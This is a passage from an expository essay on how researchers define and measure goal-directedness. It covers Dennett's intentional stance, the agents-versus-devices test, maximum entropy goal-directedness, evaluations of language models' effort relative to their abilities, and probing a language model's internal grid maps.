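A version of this also works for actions. Lionel Levine describes agents whose goal is a probability distribution over what they would like to observe. Such an agent scores each policy by its expected surprise under that distribution, minus the information it expects to gain from its observations. If the robot can always see which room it is in, the expected information equals the entropy of its position. The score is then the sum in the equation above, and a robot with the goal distribution 0.554, 0.292 and 0.154 visits the rooms with exactly those frequencies. Without the information term, it would never leave its charger, because the charger room is the least surprising.

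But the same translation works for any set of frequencies, including those of the drifter, which has no sensors or memory. It also doesn't determine what happens when the charger moves. Someone has to decide whether the robot expects to be near the charger or in the first room, which is the same as deciding which constraint persists.

The constraints describe what an outside observer believes about the system. Ramstead and colleagues also make the stronger claim that one can swap the two sides and describe what the system's internal states encode about the outside. This requires the system to have a *Markov blanket*, a set of boundary states whose values, once known, make the inside and the outside statistically independent. A log of three rooms records nothing inside the robot, so we can't use it to test this claim.

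Critics have questioned whether Markov blankets are as common as the theory requires. Ramstead and colleagues reply that blankets become almost certain to exist in large systems whose parts have few direct connections, but concede that the principle yields nothing interesting about some very small systems. They describe the principle as a method for modelling systems that look as if they hold beliefs, rather than a claim about what things really are.

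*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) extends the translation to paths by applying maximum caliber with constraints on an object's boundary. In one example, a flame burns along a fuse. The boundary is the point between the burned and unburned parts, and its temperature is constrained to equal the ignition temperature. The multiplier then gives the heat that has to enter at that point. Since even a flame can be described this way, having such a description is no evidence that a system believes anything in the ordinary sense.

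Beck and Ramstead classify objects by their boundary statistics, which cover everything that goes in and out. Two agents with the same boundary statistics have the same policy, but concluding that they have the same reward requires the assumptions of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The classification also applies only to a particular environment, so the chooser and its clone would stop counting as the same type of object if someone moved the charger.

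## Measuring whether a goal improves prediction

Nearly any behaviour fits some goal, so a good fit alone is no reason to believe that a system has one. A better reason would be that assuming the goal helps an observer predict what the system will do. *Goal-directedness*, in this sense, is how well an observer can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a goal. Several researchers have tried to measure it, and their results depend heavily on which other predictions they compare with the goal-based ones.

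### The intentional stance

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three ways to predict what something will do. An observer taking the *physical stance* predicts its behaviour from its material and the laws of physics. An observer taking the *design stance* assumes that it will do what it was built to do. Most people can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but the prediction fails if the clock can't work as designed, for example because someone has filled it with liquid helium. An observer taking the *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent and predicts that it will act on the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation. For instance, the observer would predict that a chess computer won't take a knight if doing so would mean losing a rook.

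Dennett claims that anything whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way has beliefs in the fullest sense. *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) adds that this holds "whatever its innards". On this view, beliefs are objective, but only someone who uses this predictive strategy can discern them, and the only way to confirm them is to assess how well the strategy works.

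The intentional stance is perhaps too easy to apply. Dennett uses it for clams, thermostats and apple trees, and recalls an electrician who explained lightning as wanting the best way to the ground. If a goal only had to produce correct predictions, lightning would have a goal. A passage quoted in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) sets a stricter standard, referring to systems whose behaviour an observer can predict "most efficiently" from the intentional stance. By this standard, assuming a goal must predict behaviour more efficiently than other methods do.

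*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) explains efficiency using pictures made of 900 black or white dots. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the picture shows five black bars with a few stray dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes far fewer. Even if a quarter of the dots are wrong, an ideal code needs only about 730 bits for the exceptions. If half are wrong, describing the bars saves nothing. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone has found that description.

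The same test works for behaviour, because the negative logarithm of an event's probability is the length of the message needed to record it. Dennett thinks the intentional stance usually rules out about 90% of legal chess moves. If the remaining moves are equally likely, this shortens the message by ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, per move.

However, the dot-by-dot description is the weakest possible baseline, since it amounts to guessing at random. A goal can predict behaviour better than random guessing and still do worse than a simple mechanical rule. Later measures differ in whether they compare the goal with random guessing or with a mechanical rule.

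### Devices and agents

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare goals with mechanical rules. They call a system a *device* if the observer describes it by a direct rule from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* if the observer describes it by what it tries to maximise. Let $y$ be the observed actions and $x$ the inputs. Each kind of description gets a weighted average over all its candidates:

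$$M_{\text{device}}=\sum_d w_d\,P(y\,|\,x,d),\qquad M_{\text{agent}}=\sum_u w_u\,P(y\,|\,x,u)$$

Here $d$ is a rule, $u$ is a goal, and the weights in each sum add up to one. If devices and agents are equally probable at the start, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent}\,|\,y,x)=\frac{M_{\text{agent}}}{M_{\text{agent}}+M_{\text{device}}}$$

Averaging over a collection of rules penalises flexibility. A large collection will contain a rule that fits almost any given behaviour, but that rule has only a small share of the weight.

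The test used a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where the system moves up, down, left or right. A device reacts only to its last move and to what is in the square ahead, which gives 24 situations and more than $10^{14}$ possible fixed rules. An agent wants one of the four balloons and takes the best available move except when it makes an error. Its error rate is unknown, and all rates are equally probable in advance.

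Suppose the system walks 20 steps along a corridor to a balloon, and each step is the only best move towards it. The device model starts with a probability of 1/4 for each move and learns from repetition by Laplace's rule of succession. Over the 20 steps, its probabilities multiply to 1/1,771, or 7.5 nats. The agent model multiplies a 1/4 chance of picking the right balloon by a factor of 1/21 for the unknown error rate, which gives 1/84, or 4.4 nats. The odds are therefore 21 to 1 in favour of an agent.

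Orseau and colleagues reported these values of minus the log probability, where a lower number means a better prediction:

| Behaviour | Device (nats) | Agent (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Following walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Heading straight for a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching a balloon by a roundabout route | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Changing goals on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 |
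| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight path to the balloon is about 940 times as probable under the agent description. The roundabout route took 66 steps when 36 were enough, but a device that sees only one square ahead would be even less likely to find the balloon.

Guessing each move at random gives a log loss of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, per move. For the 25 steps in circles, this totals 34.7 nats, so the agent description did worse than guessing. For the random moves, it totals 138.6 nats, which is lower than the loss for either description. The test still gave the device description a probability of 0.92 because it compared only those two descriptions, so a high probability for one description doesn't mean that it predicts well.

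The result also depends on which candidates the observer includes. The figure of 30.3 nats for changing goals comes from a model in which agents may switch goals. If they may not, the agent description takes 92.1 nats and the device predicts better. In the corridor, if the observer considered 400 equally probable goals instead of four, and only one explained the path, the agent description would take 9.0 nats and the observer would again prefer the device. A device that could sense the balloon's direction might predict the straight path as well as an agent.

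Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their definition relative. They note that a thermostat is about equally simple to describe as a device or as an agent. AlphaGo's policy network, which picks moves in the game of Go, has a very long description as a list of weights but a very short one as a system that wants to win. They also point out that a sufficiently general class of devices would include an interpreter, a program that turns any goal into a rule. Describing an agent as a device would then take at most the length of the interpreter more than describing it by its goal.

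McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove a result that seems to undermine any test of this kind. For every deterministic behaviour, one can imagine an environment and a goal that make it the only optimal behaviour. For example, any other action might make success permanently impossible. Being optimal for some goal therefore doesn't distinguish one deterministic behaviour from another. The Bayesian test still works if it gives little weight to such goals, which take about as long to describe as the behaviour itself. McGregor and colleagues doubt that these interpretations are useful, but acknowledge that their framework can't yet rank one above another.

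### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the choice between two categories with a continuous score. The observer proposes a *utility function* $U$, which plays the same role as a reward. An agent might pursue it well or badly, so the measure covers every average utility that some policy could achieve. For each average, it uses the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that achieve it. When the agent can see the full state, these are the soft-optimal policies $\pi_\beta$, with one value of the rationality parameter for each average.

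The score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG, is how much better the best of these policies predicts the agent's actions than random guessing does. If $\pi$ is the agent's real policy and $|A|$ is the number of available actions, then

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t\Bigl(\ln\pi_\beta(a_t\,|\,s_t)-\ln\frac{1}{|A|}\Bigr)\Bigr]$$

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse with cheese on its left in half the trials and on its right in the rest. The utility is +1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it. If the mouse goes towards the cheese in 80% of trials, the best-fitting $\beta$ is ln 2, at which the model predicts 80%. The average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the score is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69 nats.

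The algorithm starts with any $\beta$, computes the soft-optimal policy by the soft value recursion, and compares its average utility with the agent's. The slope of the score is

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t\ln\pi_\beta(a_t\,|\,s_t)\Bigr]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[U]$$

The search raises $\beta$ when the agent gets more average utility than the model and lowers it when the agent gets less. The curve has a single peak, so the search can't get stuck at a merely local maximum. For the 80% mouse, the model's average utility is zero at $\beta=0$ and the mouse's is 0.6, so $\beta$ rises until the model's average is also 0.6. For a perfect mouse, $\beta$ rises without limit, but the score still converges to 0.69.

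At the peak, the model and the agent have the same average utility. By the same reasoning as in Gibbs's proof, the score then equals the entropy of random actions minus the highest causal entropy possible for an agent with that average utility. So when the utility function is known, the agent's average utility is the only aspect of its behaviour that affects the score.

Doubling all the utilities halves the best $\beta$ and leaves the score unchanged. If $\beta$ were fixed at one, doubling the utilities would improve the average log probability for a perfect mouse from −0.13 to −0.018, even though its behaviour stayed the same. Reversing the sign of the utilities doesn't change the score either, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving negative scores to agents that do worse than random if an observer wants to tell the two mice apart.

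The score ranges from zero, for random actions, to $\ln |A|$ for each decision, so a mouse that makes ten perfect choices between two actions can score 6.9 nats. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the higher score for a longer run of good choices as more evidence of goal-directedness, since a longer run is less likely to be an accident. If the agent's actions can't affect the utility, the score is zero.

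When the utility function is unknown, the observer can search a class of utility functions and take the highest score. If utility depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are three cases: the mouse wants it, avoids it or doesn't care. In larger problems, the utility function can be a neural network that the algorithm adjusts together with $\beta$. This search may miss the best function, so it gives only a lower bound on the highest score in the class.

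MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an agent's actions can affect a distant outcome only through an earlier one, the agent's score for the earlier outcome is at least as high as its score for the distant one. As they put it, an agent directed at what happens next week must also be directed at what happens tomorrow. An observer therefore needn't follow the consequences indefinitely to find evidence of a goal.

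### Walking along a cliff

The experiments used CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in one top corner and has to reach the other without stepping onto the cliff between them. Wind pushes it an extra square towards the cliff 30% of the time. The reward is 10 on the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

In one experiment, the researchers mixed random moves into a good policy. With 10% random moves, the true reward scored 2.4 nats and the best reward that a neural network could find scored 26.1. At 50% these scores fell to 0.20 and 2.9, and at 90% both were below 0.1. The gap is probably so large because a few random steps beside a cliff greatly reduce the average reward, and the score for the true reward uses only that average. The network could find a reward that made the same moves look more purposeful.

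The other experiment used optimal policies and made the task easier by enlarging the goal:

| Length of the goal region (squares) | True reward (nats) | Best reward found (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

When more policies do well, success is weaker evidence of a goal, so the score for the true reward falls, apart from a small rise at the end. The score for the network's reward stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, as if it wanted only those. In the first row, the network's reward scores lower than the true reward, which illustrates that the search gives only a lower bound.

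MacDermott and colleagues state several limits. Calculating the score requires running other policies in the agent's environment, so a log of past behaviour isn't enough. The calculation may also be infeasible in large problems. The score depends on the variables the observer chooses. Any deterministic agent gets the maximum score if the target is its own actions, so measuring a language model against the text it writes would be uninformative. If an agent pursues something the observer hasn't thought of, its score may be misleadingly low.

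The score also covers only the situations the agent meets. Two policies that differ in a single early move can take the agent to different parts of the environment and get very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that deliberately changing the environment might distinguish real goals from spurious ones.

### The random baseline

A high MEG score shows that a goal predicts behaviour better than chance, but not that it predicts better than a goal-free model fitted to the same behaviour. Suppose that two mice each reach the cheese in 80% of trials, so both score 0.19. One succeeds 80% of the time on either side. The other always succeeds when the cheese is on the right but only 60% of the time when it is on the left, because it tends to turn right.

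A comparison in the style of Orseau and colleagues separates them. The goal model supposes that the mouse wants the cheese and has one unknown error rate. The habit model has an unknown probability of turning right for each position of the cheese and doesn't mention wanting. The costs over 100 trials, 50 on each side, are:

| Mouse | MEG (nats per trial) | Random guessing | Goal | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
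| Always reaches the cheese | 0.69 | 69.3 | 4.6 | 7.9 |
| Even-handed | 0.19 | 69.3 | 52.3 | 54.0 |
| Lopsided | 0.19 | 69.3 | 52.3 | 39.3 |

For the lopsided mouse, predictions based on the goal score 17 nats better than chance but 13 nats worse than predictions based on the habit. For the other two, the goal scores only a few nats better than the habit, and that advantage comes from having one number to fit instead of two. The robot in three rooms raises the same problem. If an observer treats its sampled positions as choices, the score for staying near the charger is 0.124 nats per visit, whether the robot chooses its rooms or drifts down a slope.

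A goal cannot predict an agent's behaviour better than a goal-free model that has had unlimited data from the same situations. With that much data, the model equals the agent's real policy, and nothing has a higher average log probability than the real policy. A goal can improve prediction only when data are scarce or the situation changes. In a small grid, counting actions soon predicts behaviour as well as the goal does, but in a large environment where most situations occur once, a goal that covers all of them could keep its advantage indefinitely.

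### Effort and ability

An agent may pursue a goal wholeheartedly and still do badly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model's results with what its own abilities should allow:

$$\text{goal-directedness}=\frac{\text{actual result}-\text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of its abilities}-\text{random result}}$$

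In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but every measurement has an error of about 10%. A separate test shows how accurately the model estimates the height of a single block, and the researchers simulate how tall a tower it would build with that accuracy. For example, if random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated towers 17.3 cm and the model's real towers 16.6 cm, the model would score 1.6/2.3, or 0.70.

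Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from early 2025 or before. All took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. The ranking of the models was similar across four tasks. Encouraging one model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but it still didn't use its full abilities.

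This measures how much of its ability a model applies to a goal stated in the prompt. It doesn't test whether the goal predicts the model's actions better than another description would. A low score could also reflect a competing goal, such as finishing quickly, and Everitt and colleagues note that training may have encouraged this.

### Can anyone measure it objectively?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues against maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) as a measure of goal-directedness. Some of its objections concern odd cases. If there is no cheese in the grid, every mouse scores zero, the highest score available, so a wandering mouse is rated as goal-directed as any other. The same happens if the cheese is replaced by a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. These cases only slightly weaken the case for MEG, because a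 score of zero means only that the observations contain no evidence of the goal, and an observer can look for evidence by putting the cheese back.

The objection about detail is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or only something yellow. It might want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. If an observer has only ever seen the mouse with one kind of cheese, all these goals predict its behaviour equally well. Experiments can separate some of them, for example by offering bread. But someone has to think of the alternatives first, and the list has no natural end.

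Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that smell the same cheese and watch each other. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Modelling each mouse's beliefs about the other's beliefs soon becomes infeasible. An observer can avoid this by treating the second mouse's actual behaviour as part of the first mouse's environment. The score then describes the first mouse only as long as the second keeps behaving the same way.

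*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that an observer has to make several commitments before attributing agency to anything, starting with which entity to consider. The paper calls these commitments a reference frame and regards the choice as arbitrary.

A defender can reply that a quantity may depend on a frame of reference and still be objective. A train's speed depends on what the observer measures it against, but observers who state their frames agree about it. Likewise, the mouse's score of 0.19 can be calculated once someone fixes the utility function, the variables, the environment and the baseline. Whether Dennett's picture can be described more briefly in terms of its bars is also a fact about the dots. The comparison with speed is imperfect, though, because there is no known rule for converting scores between choices of variables, as there is for converting speeds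 between frames.

Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions, but they deny that a score reveals an underlying property of the system. Their view is close to Dennett's in *Intentional Systems* (1971), where something is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it.

Rajcic and Søgaard are equally doubtful about looking for goals inside a system. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024), one of the papers they criticise, calls a policy goal-directed if it is nearly optimal for many sparse rewards, meaning rewards that are zero almost everywhere. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two sorting tasks, then tested whether another program could identify from each network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no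 better than chance. They conclude that many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. The experiment is weak evidence about larger systems, though, because sorting points into two groups involves little pursuit of a goal, and the program was given only the weights, not the network's activity during a task.

As an alternative, they propose simulating groups of agents in realistic settings and watching what happens. They acknowledge that people keep finding new uses for AI agents, so current simulations may not resemble later conditions.

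### Behaviour and internal maps in a language model

An agent that takes a wrong turn may lack the goal, or it may be mistaken about where things are. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, proposed checking whether a system's internal workings are consistent with beliefs and a goal, instead of comparing predictions. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried something similar with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. They gave it a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time.

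The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes. The model chose an optimal move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. In full mazes the rate fell to 67%. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. A fixed habit such as turning right would fail under these changes, but a rule that reacts to the goal's position on the map could still work.

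When the model needed a key to open a door, it reached the goal every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, which was now useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In another grid with two equally short routes, it collected a useless key on one of them in 67% of runs. It then reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% without the key. The stated goal therefore doesn't fully account for the model's choices. The researchers suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games.

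They then looked for a representation of the grid inside the language model by training *probes*, small classifiers that predict what each square contains from the model's internal activity. The better probe was right about 70% of the time. It placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but was poor at locating walls. Probe accuracy fell from 75% to 60% after the model had reasoned about its move.

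We can use the decoded maps to judge a move against the grid as the model apparently represents it. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate internal map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The 58% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often an inaccurate map would make a wrong move look optimal by chance.

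Over all moves, the decoded maps predicted the model's behaviour slightly worse than the real grid did. Averaged over grid sizes, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded maps and 86.9% on the real ones. When the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps predicted behaviour better than the real grid. But allowing more positions also makes more moves count as optimal, so some improvement would occur even if the extra positions were unrelated to the model's beliefs.

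Probes could also predict some of the model's later moves. They predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time from the model's activity after reasoning and 42% from its activity before reasoning, compared with 25% for random guessing. From the activity before reasoning, they predicted all five of the next moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Guessing is again a weak baseline. Successive moves along a path tend to go in the same direction, so a predictor based only on how such paths usually run would also beat it.

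Decoding a map from the model doesn't show that the model uses it. To test whether it does, Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from grids in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they made the replacement in all layers at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the model gave its answer. Changing a single layer at the places where the probes had read the maps had no effect.
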